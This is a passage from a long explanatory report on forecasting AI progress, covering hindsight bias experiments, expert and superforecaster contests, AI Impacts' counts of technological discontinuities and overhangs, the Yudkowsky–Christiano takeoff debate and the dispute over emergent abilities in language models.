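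This sign can mislead in both directions. Karpathy's miniature vision transformer did badly, although the design later succeeded at larger sizes. Wen's procedures looked better at small scale than at large. Trends measured over a thousandfold range of sizes are more reliable than trends measured over a tenfold range, but projects short of compute, for which the test would be most useful, cannot cover the wider range.

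Before the money runs out, backers could at least write down which input they think is missing, how much of it they need and what the method should then achieve. Zaremba came close when he said that robotics lacked data, and his claim can now be tested. In 2024 OpenAI began hiring for a new robotics team, and several companies have since collected large sets of recorded robot movements to train general models. If those models learn many household tasks, he was right about the missing input. The simulated practice that OpenAI relied on in 2019 would count as ahead of its time only if it turned out to be a large part of the method that worked.

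## Did anyone predict these breakthroughs beforehand?

Predictions written down in advance help historians because nobody can adjust them once the outcome is known. Later recollections are a poor substitute because of hindsight bias. If compute, data and method were visibly coming together before 2012, some people should have said so at the time.

### What knowing the outcome does to a judgment

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports the standard experiments. Students in Israel read 150-word descriptions of events they were unlikely to know. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, who had only about 12,000 men but fought on ground that suited them. There were four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the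 passage. Four other groups were each told that a different outcome had happened, so three of them were told something false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome was, given the passage.

Students who did not know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 percent on average, and students who believed that the British had won put it at 57.2 percent. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory, which never happened, rose from 21.3 to 38.4 percent among students who believed that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different events, which gave 24 comparisons. Being told that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

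Students who believed in different outcomes also disagreed about which facts mattered. One sentence in the passage says that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. CUDA and ImageNet may likewise look more important to a historian of AlexNet than they did to people in 2009.

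Fischhoff allows that some of the rise could be reasonable, since an outcome is information. But in another experiment, students overestimated what they would have known without being told the outcome, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

Later studies found a modest average effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a difference of 0.39 standard deviations between the estimates of people who knew the outcome and those of people who did not. If the estimates follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 percent of those who do not. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier analysis of 122 studies, found a correlation of 0.17, which is nearly the same size. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to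 foresight*, a page that tracks replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. One, with 890 people, succeeded and two failed. So hindsight bias is a reason to discount a history somewhat, but not to reject it.

One remedy for hindsight bias is to have people explain how things could have turned out differently. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff gave people the results of scientific studies and asked some of them to consider how the opposite result might have happened. This reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The exercise can backfire if it is too hard. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found that people who had to list ten ways the Gurkha war could have ended differently became more biased, apparently because they struggled to think of ten.

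For AlexNet, the exercise would be to explain how a conventional program could have won the 2012 contest by a point. This is easy, because a conventional program would have won if the Toronto team had not entered.

### Hardware trends and doubters before 2012

The roboticist Hans Moravec came closest to forecasting the AI boom from hardware trends. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he estimated that a computer would need about 1 billion instructions per second to detect edges and motion as well as the human retina does. Because the brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, he estimated that matching it would take about 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. Extending past trends, he expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. He also argued that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get access to faster computers.

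Moravec's hardware forecast was good. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card released in 2025 at about $2,000, does roughly 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second, although a calculation on a graphics card is not quite the same as one of his instructions. His dates for robots were much worse. In 1999 he expected person-sized robots to do simple household chores by 2010. OpenAI still had not achieved this when it disbanded its robotics team in 2021.

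Moravec thought compute was the limiting factor and expected the programs to follow. His forecast gave no reason to expect image recognition to jump once someone had labeled a million photographs, so it supports a story about hardware better than one about converging breakthroughs. gwern counts Moravec and Schmidhuber among the few who foresaw how things would go. But gwern also thinks that talk of brain-equivalent computers by 2010 or 2030 sounded like wishful thinking, and cannot remember any chart of neural networks' performance that should have convinced a skeptic.

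People who saw the ingredients separately were mostly unimpressed. A mentor told Li that she had taken ImageNet too far, and that the trick was to grow with one's field and not to leap so far ahead of it. The organizers of the 2009 vision conference treated ImageNet as an ordinary paper and gave it a poster. According to Understanding AI, downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, and Nvidia's directors worried that the low share price would attract corporate raiders. The ImageNet contest drew fewer entries in its second year than in its first.

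The conference program, the contest entries and the download counts date from the time, so they are better evidence than the mentor's remark, which Li published in a memoir long after ImageNet had become famous. Doubters improve a story about a visionary, so she may have remembered them and forgotten the people who were mildly encouraging. The download counts are still ambiguous, because CUDA served many kinds of scientific work and its downloads could have fallen for reasons unrelated to neural networks.

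Hinton saw part of the combination early. In 2009 his group trained a speech recognition network with CUDA, and he presented the surprisingly good results at a conference. By his later account, he told a thousand researchers there to buy Nvidia cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one, and the company refused. His advice is the nearest thing to a correct forecast from before AlexNet, though he then helped make it come true.

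All of this counts against the claim that the convergence was visible. If it had been, CUDA's downloads would probably have risen after ImageNet came out. The convergence could still have been real, since inputs can come together without anyone noticing. But a forecaster who hopes to spot the next one needs signs that people can recognize in advance, and few people recognized them in 2011. The mentor's advice was not foolish, because the programs that most vision researchers used in 2007 could do little with so many pictures, as the contests of 2010 and 2011 confirmed.

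### What experts expected of computer Go

The record of predictions is longer for Go. In 1997, after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years, or even longer, before a computer beat humans at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, the author of Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that it would take maybe ten years, but added that he did not like to make predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later.

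Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, predicted the timing of the Go breakthrough correctly but was wrong about the method. He wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2007 that engineers could build a world-champion Go machine within ten years, and he expected it to win by brute-force search, as Deep Blue had. AlphaGo instead depended on neural networks that had learned which moves were worth searching.

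A bet about amateur Go was a more accurate forecast than most of the interviews. In 1997 the computer scientist John Tromp, an amateur of about first-dan strength, bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a match by the end of 2010. He won the deciding match in December 2010 by four games to nil, but lost to the program Zen by three games to one just over a year later. His opponent in the bet had been only about a year too optimistic, on a forecast made 13 years ahead.

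Experts most misjudged the distance between a professional and a champion. gwern recalls that in October 2015 people expected a program to beat a professional in a few years and the world champion perhaps a decade or two later. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional, that month and Lee Sedol five months later. Lee had studied the published games against Fan Hui and still predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. By training its networks for a few more months, a company could close a gap between players that would take a person years of work.

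The falling handicaps described earlier pointed to an even game with a professional in late 2016, so a forecaster who extended that trend would have made a better prediction than most experts. But it is easier to pick the right trend in hindsight. The rise in Go programs' ratings on the KGS server had slowed before 2015, and a forecaster who extended that trend instead would have expected a longer wait.

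### Forecasting contests since 2021

Records of interviews and bets survive haphazardly, but the organizers of a forecasting contest set the questions in advance and keep every answer, right or wrong. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged such a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. The forecasters expected the best program to score 12.7 percent on MATH, a collection of competition problems, in June 2022, and about 52 percent in June 2025. A Google model scored 50.3 percent in June 2022, close to what they had expected for June 2025. They also underestimated progress on a test of general knowledge, but they overestimated it on a test of how well image-recognition programs handle images altered to fool them.

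The contest continued until 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, giving very low odds to results as high as those that occurred. Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record on earlier questions, mostly about politics and world affairs. Those at Hypermind were furthest off, while Steinhardt and the users of Metaculus, another forecasting site, were the most accurate.

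A larger tournament in 2022 gathered predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those predictions with the first results. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
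| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These forecasts are poor, but they shouldn't be counted as four separate failures. All four results came from the rapid improvement of language models, so anyone who underestimated that would have missed on every question. The same forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated green technology. They expected machines to remove between 0.32 and 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

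AI forecasters have not always been too cautious. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect faster progress than occurred. Experts who had seen earlier predictions fail had some reason to be careful.

Forecasters did better on 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored predictions that 421 survey respondents made around the end of 2024.

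| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research tasks in machine learning (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, easier tiers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
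| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 24 percent by the time some people answered. The 421 respondents were also mostly readers of an AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. A group that expects fast progress will do well in a year when progress is fast. But respondents with longer timelines did about as well on the benchmarks, so those expectations alone do not explain the result. The group still underestimated revenue by nearly half.

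By the time a spring 2026 survey closed, AI had already passed or come close to its median forecasts for the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel, LEAP, how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The starting value was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median answers as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey ended, the evaluation group METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

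Simple methods do well in these contests. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still showed no advantage over the formula. Scaling laws worked for a similar reason, since they let OpenAI extend a measured trend. MATH had no such trend in 2021, when the best score was about 7 percent and only one year of results existed.

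### Right forecasts among many wrong ones

Moravec's and Feng-hsiung Hsu's predictions are easy to find today because they came true. Suppose 30 people each pick a year at random from the next 50 for some breakthrough, and a guess counts as right if it falls within two years of the true date. Each guess has about a 10 percent chance, so on average about three people will be right, and the chance that at least one will be is 1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or 96 percent. A historian could therefore almost always find someone who predicted the breakthrough, even if everyone had guessed at random.

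In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, going back to the 1950s, of when human-level AI would arrive. Some of the predicted dates had already passed. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts, and over a third of all the predictions gave a date 15 to 25 years after they were made.

A forecast with a reason attached is better evidence than a bare date, because people can check the reason separately. Grace found that about half of the progress in Go came from better hardware, which fits Moravec's claim that programs improve along with hardware. Moravec correctly predicted what would come, but his dates were unreliable. The classic example of a forecast with the wrong date is from 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39.

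To support the convergence story, a forecast must say roughly when a breakthrough will come as well as that it will come. The story says that a breakthrough comes *because* its inputs have just met, so someone watching the inputs should be able to name an approximate date. "Neural networks will work one day" was a correct forecast in 1990, but it would have been equally correct if AlexNet had come in 2005 or 2025.

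### A million-dollar problem

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve one. *Wave 2* (2025) reports median answers of 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. The Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had only 17 forecasters and stricter terms, including publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Their median date was December 2035.

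Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported on September 8, 2026, about a year after the survey, that OpenAI had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up".

The result does not prove that 20 percent was a bad estimate, since one in five events with that probability should happen. The experts also had to estimate when the institute would recognize a solution. It waits at least two years after publication, and the only earlier award took more than seven. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2 percent for 2027 almost entirely because of that rule. The 2027 question will therefore count as a "no", and Mayland will score well on it, although AI found the solution in 2026. He gave 40 percent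 for 2030, twice the median.

Much of the disagreement was about whom to believe. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Experts with high estimates often cited him. Some with low estimates ignored him or distrusted companies' announcements, and one cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. The solution appeared about two months after Hassabis's period ended, and press reports had named Navier–Stokes as the problem he meant, so his forecast was close on the date and the subject, although a rival company found the solution. Executives of AI companies make many confident forecasts, and this one gets attention partly because it nearly came true.

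Two weeks before the announcement, Brown University (2026) described the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano's use of AI to find blow-ups in related equations and mentioned hopes for Navier–Stokes, but gave no date. The timing depended on events that outsiders could not see. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had a breakthrough on August 15 after almost a year of work on related problems. OpenAI says it started its own attempt after hearing rumors on September 1, and that its agents finished on September 5, according to the statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

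## How often do technologies really jump, and can the measurement miss a jump?

Famous AI results cannot show how often technologies jump, because many of them are famous for being sudden. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) searched for jumps in ships, bridges, explosives, superconductors and other fields. Katja Grace and three coauthors wanted to estimate how often jumps occur across technologies. If they are rare in general, anyone who expects one in AI needs a specific reason.

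### Turning a jump into years

The researchers pick a metric, such as the height of the tallest building, collect its record values over time and estimate how fast the record had been rising. They then work out how long the old rate would have taken to produce the newest gain, and subtract the time that actually passed:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / yearly rate − years since the last value

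In AI Impacts' example, a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large, and uses "substantial" for both.

Whether an advance counts as a jump, and how large a jump, depends on the shape of the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* assumes that a record grows either by a steady amount or by a steady percentage, unless the data clearly show something else. Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives went from about half the power of the same weight of TNT to about twice its power, which is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had about 4,500 times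 the power of TNT. Getting from 2 to 4,500 takes a little over 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years at the old rate, which is near AI Impacts' own figure of about 7,000. If explosives had instead improved by a steady amount each year, the same jump would equal three million years of progress.

The British steamship *Great Eastern* is a harder case. When it appeared in 1858, it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ships had been growing by a steady percentage, it was about 400 years early. But the Royal Navy's largest warships had been growing along a curve that kept steepening, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Because of such cases, a researcher also judged whether each jump was a clear break from a well-established trend. The group calls the jumps that met this test robust.

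### What the count found

AI Impacts investigated 38 trends in 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial discontinuity, and 15 had a large one. The 88 substantial discontinuities came from 63 events. Only ten events caused a discontinuity that was both large and robust.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
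| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
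| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic containing yttrium, barium and copper | 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large and robust jump. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. Because this selection wasn't random, they call their result a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. Even in this sample, large robust jumps contributed only 14 percent of the progress in an average trend.

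A technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it had made a large jump. Penicillin did not cause a jump of even ten years of progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jump that large between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet was only three to six years ahead of a trend that covered only a short period.

The first nonstop transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Airplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed didn't count in the record for crossing the ocean until one had the range to do it. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. In 1919, a converted bomber finally had the range, and it crossed about four times as fast as a liner. The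 speed that had built up before airplanes could use it for a crossing was an overhang, and someone who followed the range and speed of airplanes could have seen the jump coming.

Jumps were also more common in trends that tracked one feature of a product, such as its size or height. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. A rich sponsor can produce such a jump by building a giant ship, even an unprofitable one like the *Great Eastern*, which lost money for years. Trends closer to what users wanted, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, were smoother. AlphaGo, with its unusually large team, fits this pattern.

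Progress often sped up after a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and 14 of those changes coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discoveries of the late 1980s and by 5.7 degrees a year after them. Progress on ImageNet also sped up after AlexNet. A forecaster who sees a jump should therefore probably expect more fast progress, although Grace described the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

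### A count from a list nobody made for the purpose

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to find a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, he judged that 19 had a jump in their history, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 percent of the list. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 14 to 37 percent around that figure.

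A researcher who had worked on the AI Impacts count pointed out that the two percentages apply to different stages of selection. Sempere's 24 percent is the share of all technologies that appear to have had a big jump. The 32 percent is the share of promising candidates with usable data that still had a large, robust jump once its size was calculated. Eight items were on both lists, and the larger investigation had confirmed a jump in three of them. If three eighths of Sempere's 12 cases were also confirmed, about 9 percent of technologies would have had a large, robust jump, close to Sempere's guess of 8 percent.

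The researcher also objected that some entries on the Wikipedia list are much broader than others. The robotics entry covers hundreds of technologies and the condom entry only one, so a broad entry is likely to contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. Sempere found big jumps in 24 percent of the broad entries and the same share of the narrow ones, though the broad entries had more medium-sized jumps.

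Other readers disputed individual cases. One argued that petroleum had jumped only in how much people used, which does not show a jump in how well they could heat a home or travel. The same reader noted that the type of transistor on Sempere's list was at first slower and less reliable than its rival. Another cited data showing that computing per dollar improved at about the same pace before and after that transistor was invented in 1959. Airplanes posed a different problem because there was no earlier record of powered flight to compare them with.

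Sempere's list is a better sample than one collected by asking people for sudden inventions, but his judgments are looser. It also includes only technologies that mattered enough to get into an encyclopedia's history, so inventions that never worked are missing from both counts. Together, the counts suggest that perhaps one technology in ten has had a large, clear jump at some point in its history, which usually spans many decades.

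### Searching for overhangs

If something outside a technology interrupts it while its inputs keep improving, an overhang should appear in the historical record as a stop followed by a very rapid rise once the interruption ends. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for this pattern because some people oppose a pause in AI development on the grounds that faster chips would pile up during it. He went through the 21 case studies and 135 entries in the Performance Curve Database, a Santa Fe Institute collection of cost and production histories. In several hundred graphs, he found one near-example.

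Drivers stopped setting land speed records in 1939, when the Second World War began, and made little further progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engines improved greatly because air forces needed jets. Private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958, when airlines began flying the Boeing 707. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very fast progress followed, but the record did not quite return to its prewar trend. Heninger adds that few people had much money at stake in the land speed record, and that in a more important field someone would probably have adopted the better engines sooner.

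He also looked at Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Factories improved in those years and other countries kept brewing, so the cost of making alcohol should have dropped sharply when the ban ended. He could not find comparable prices from before and after, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which is not what you would expect from a sharp drop in cost.

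Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs after a ban are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled people move to other fields, and the inputs may improve more slowly when a major customer stops buying. The last reason is important for AI because AI companies buy so many of the chips that would have to keep improving, whereas jet engines did not depend on demand from racing drivers.

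Heninger's search is good evidence about interruptions from outside a technology, but weaker evidence about convergence stories. The delays in those stories have causes inside the technology. No ban held back neural networks before 2012, for example. Heninger deliberately excluded pauses with internal causes, but he did come across some, and one of them is the best-documented convergence in either investigation.

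### Three changes at once in optical fiber

Engineers judge a fiber-optic link by multiplying the data it carries per second by the distance the signal travels before it needs a relay. From the 1970s, this product rose fairly steadily through several generations of technology. Each generation improved quickly at first, then leveled off as engineers ran into its limits. In most cases, one significant change was enough to start the next generation.

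The fourth generation was different. Heninger, who relies on a history by the optics researcher Govind Agrawal, reports that it needed three changes at the same time. Systems of this generation amplify light directly instead of converting it to an electrical signal and back at each relay, and they send many signals down one fiber in different colors. The generation arrived later than the trend suggested, and progress was then faster than after the other transitions until the record returned to the earlier trend, which continued for at least another decade.

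This is the pattern that convergence stories describe. Heninger found it by examining every generation of a technology, not by starting with a celebrated breakthrough and looking for its causes, so the same record includes the slower transition and the ordinary ones. It is also a modest example, because although the convergence explains why one step came late and was steep, a few years afterward the technology was no further along than its old trend would have predicted.

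Particle accelerators had a similar history. Progress slowed as one design reached its limits and sped up after the next design appeared. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in either field.

### Jumps that do not count

The fiber-optic burst does not count as a discontinuity because the last term in the formula subtracts the years that have passed. Suppose again that a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two a year. It then stays at 600 for a century, until a new device raises it to 800 overnight. The gain is worth 100 years of progress, but 100 years have passed, so the discontinuity is zero. AI Impacts notes that a century's expected progress arriving at once "does not count as a discontinuity."

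The rule makes sense for judging whether a technology has pulled ahead of its long-run trend, but it is a serious limitation if the question is whether stocks of unused inputs ever come into use all at once. The formula counts only the part of the gain that goes beyond the old trend, so it can miss a new device that someone who had lived through the quiet century would reasonably have called a jump.

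Measuring only jumps can miss a large change of pace, as the land speed record shows. When AI Impacts treats all the records as one trend, it finds no jump of more than ten years' progress, even though the pace rose about 90-fold around the arrival of jet cars, from 1.8 miles an hour per year to 164. The group did report this change of pace, and when it split the records into several trends, it found four jumps of between 12 and 25 years. Reporting a second number alongside the discontinuity, such as the pace during the burst divided by the average pace over the previous 20 years, would make overhangs visible.

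The investigation also leaves out first appearances. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* notes that every metric must at some point rise from zero, so a factory's first scooter of some brand counts as infinitely many years of progress in the number of those scooters. The group sets these cases aside as common and uninteresting, and argues that a new ability that mattered would also show up in some broader measure people already tracked, such as profit. That is often true, but it can take years. Language models could write usable computer code some time before that made much difference to any company's profits, and a historian with only the broader measure would date the change too late and think it more gradual than it was.

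### Precursors that people look for afterward

Missing data can make a gradual advance look like a jump. AI Impacts estimates that Eli Whitney's famous cotton gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per person. Two obscure gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to have been more than a thousand years ahead, probably because nobody recorded the gins before them.

*Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a later post from the AI Impacts blog, reports that candidate jumps often shrank or disappeared on investigation, because lesser-known advances shortly before them had already achieved some or all of the gain. Lasers, for instance, followed explosive flashes from the Manhattan Project that were already much brighter than any searchlight.

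These precursors were real, and leaving them out would exaggerate the jump. But researchers look for precursors only because something famous came later. If lasers had come to nothing, nobody would have searched wartime records for bright flashes. Such a search can only add points before the famous event, and each one makes the event look less sudden.

One check is to ask who knew about the precursor at the time. Vision researchers could have taken the Swiss traffic-sign network into account because it was in the news before AlexNet. An unpublished prototype or a forgotten patent could not have helped anyone forecast what came next, so it belongs in a history of the technology but not in an estimate of how surprised people should have been.

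### A smooth measure can usually be found

Whether a technology appears to jump also depends on the metric a researcher chooses. The telegraph cable of 1858 was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend for a message of 140 characters. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, so there was no jump in the time to send a long letter. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power for their weight, but AI Impacts could not find clear evidence that they were a cheaper way to destroy things.

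In AI, the same progress can look steady or sudden depending on how a test is scored. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and one wrong step spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will solve 0.9<sup>30</sup> of the problems, or about 4 percent. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will solve 74 percent. The table shows what happens if the chance of a mistake at each step halves every year.

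| Year | Steps right | Whole problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 90% | 4% |
| 3 | 95% | 21% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 47% |
| 5 | 98.75% | 69% |

The middle column rises more slowly each year, while the right-hand column goes from almost nothing to more than two thirds in four years. The right-hand column matters to someone who needs a finished proof, but the middle one is more useful for predicting when finished proofs will arrive. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never catches them, so a model that checks its own work would do better than the table shows.

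Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. A minor journal reports a small improvement on some test the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed the year it goes from 66 to 200. A historian who later finds the right measure can show that the rate of progress never changed.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on drawing the curve in hindsight

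That essay summarizes a long 2021 argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback. Christiano expects the effects of AI to build up gradually. As a test, he predicts that the world's output will double within some four-year period before it doubles within a single year. His main reason is that anyone who can build a powerful system could have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and with so much money at stake, someone would have.

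Yudkowsky agrees that a slightly worse version of a technology nearly always exists, but denies that its effect is only slightly smaller. An hour before physicists at the University of Chicago started the first nuclear chain reaction, their pile of uranium and graphite could almost sustain one, and it was useless as a source of power. He also sees no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin with most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. In his view, a historian can always find a precursor or a smooth graph after the fact, but this gives no indication of how events will feel to the people living through them.

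Christiano and Yudkowsky tested their disagreement on Go. Christiano relied on Grace's measurement that Go programs improved by one stone a year. The best programs of 2012 were as strong as a good amateur, and AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger when it beat Fan Hui in 2015, so by this measure it was roughly on schedule. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had searched through the possible measures after AlphaGo until they found one that made it look predictable. Christiano correctly replied that Grace's graph was older than AlphaGo's victories, since she published her study in 2013.

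Christiano also gave a calculation that was worse for his own side. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, was about 3,200 rating points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years early. He reduced this to about ten years because the newer program used more hardware and because games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences in rating. So measured against a single trend drawn in advance, AlphaGo was either on time or about a decade early, depending on whether the calculation stops in 2015 or 2017.

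Christiano thinks such jumps mostly happen where few people have been working, and expects them to get smaller as companies spend more. AI Impacts makes a related argument with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 meters a second. Manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, so the first such gun would be far better but also far more expensive, and buyers would see no great jump in value for money. The smoother record of the metrics that people cared about most somewhat supports this argument. But manufacturers can spend this way only if they know to aim for 500 meters a second. If gwern is right, neural network researchers before 2012 had no such target.

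Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that predictions made in advance would be better evidence than graphs drawn afterward, but they found it hard to agree on a question. They eventually both forecast whether an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano said 4 percent, then raised it to 8 after looking at past problems. Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but his probability was only about twice Christiano's, so this result should only about double the odds anyone gives his view over Christiano's. They would need many such questions to settle the matter.

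### Emergent abilities

The same dispute arose over language models. In 2022 Jason Wei, then at Google, and his colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that large models have, that smaller ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On three-digit addition, the small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion weights.

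In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A test of addition usually gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they counted the changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one, performance improved steadily with model size. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities others had reported on a large set of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. To show that scoring could create the effect, they produced similar jumps in image-recognition networks that nobody had thought of as having emergent abilities.

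Their paper explains many of the curves, but scoring rules don't account for all of them. In 2024 a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing compared models of different sizes at many points in their training. On some tasks, the models did no better than chance until their loss, or prediction error, fell below a certain level. This happened even when the scoring rule gave partial credit.

Researchers have since studied whether they can predict the jumps, which matters more to a forecaster than whether the jumps are real. Charlie Snell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in 2024 that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in smaller models. By comparing several small models trained this way, they could sometimes predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability without the extra training. This is useful, but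 compute in the field has grown about fourfold every year, so the method looks only about a year ahead. It also works only for tasks that someone has already thought to test.

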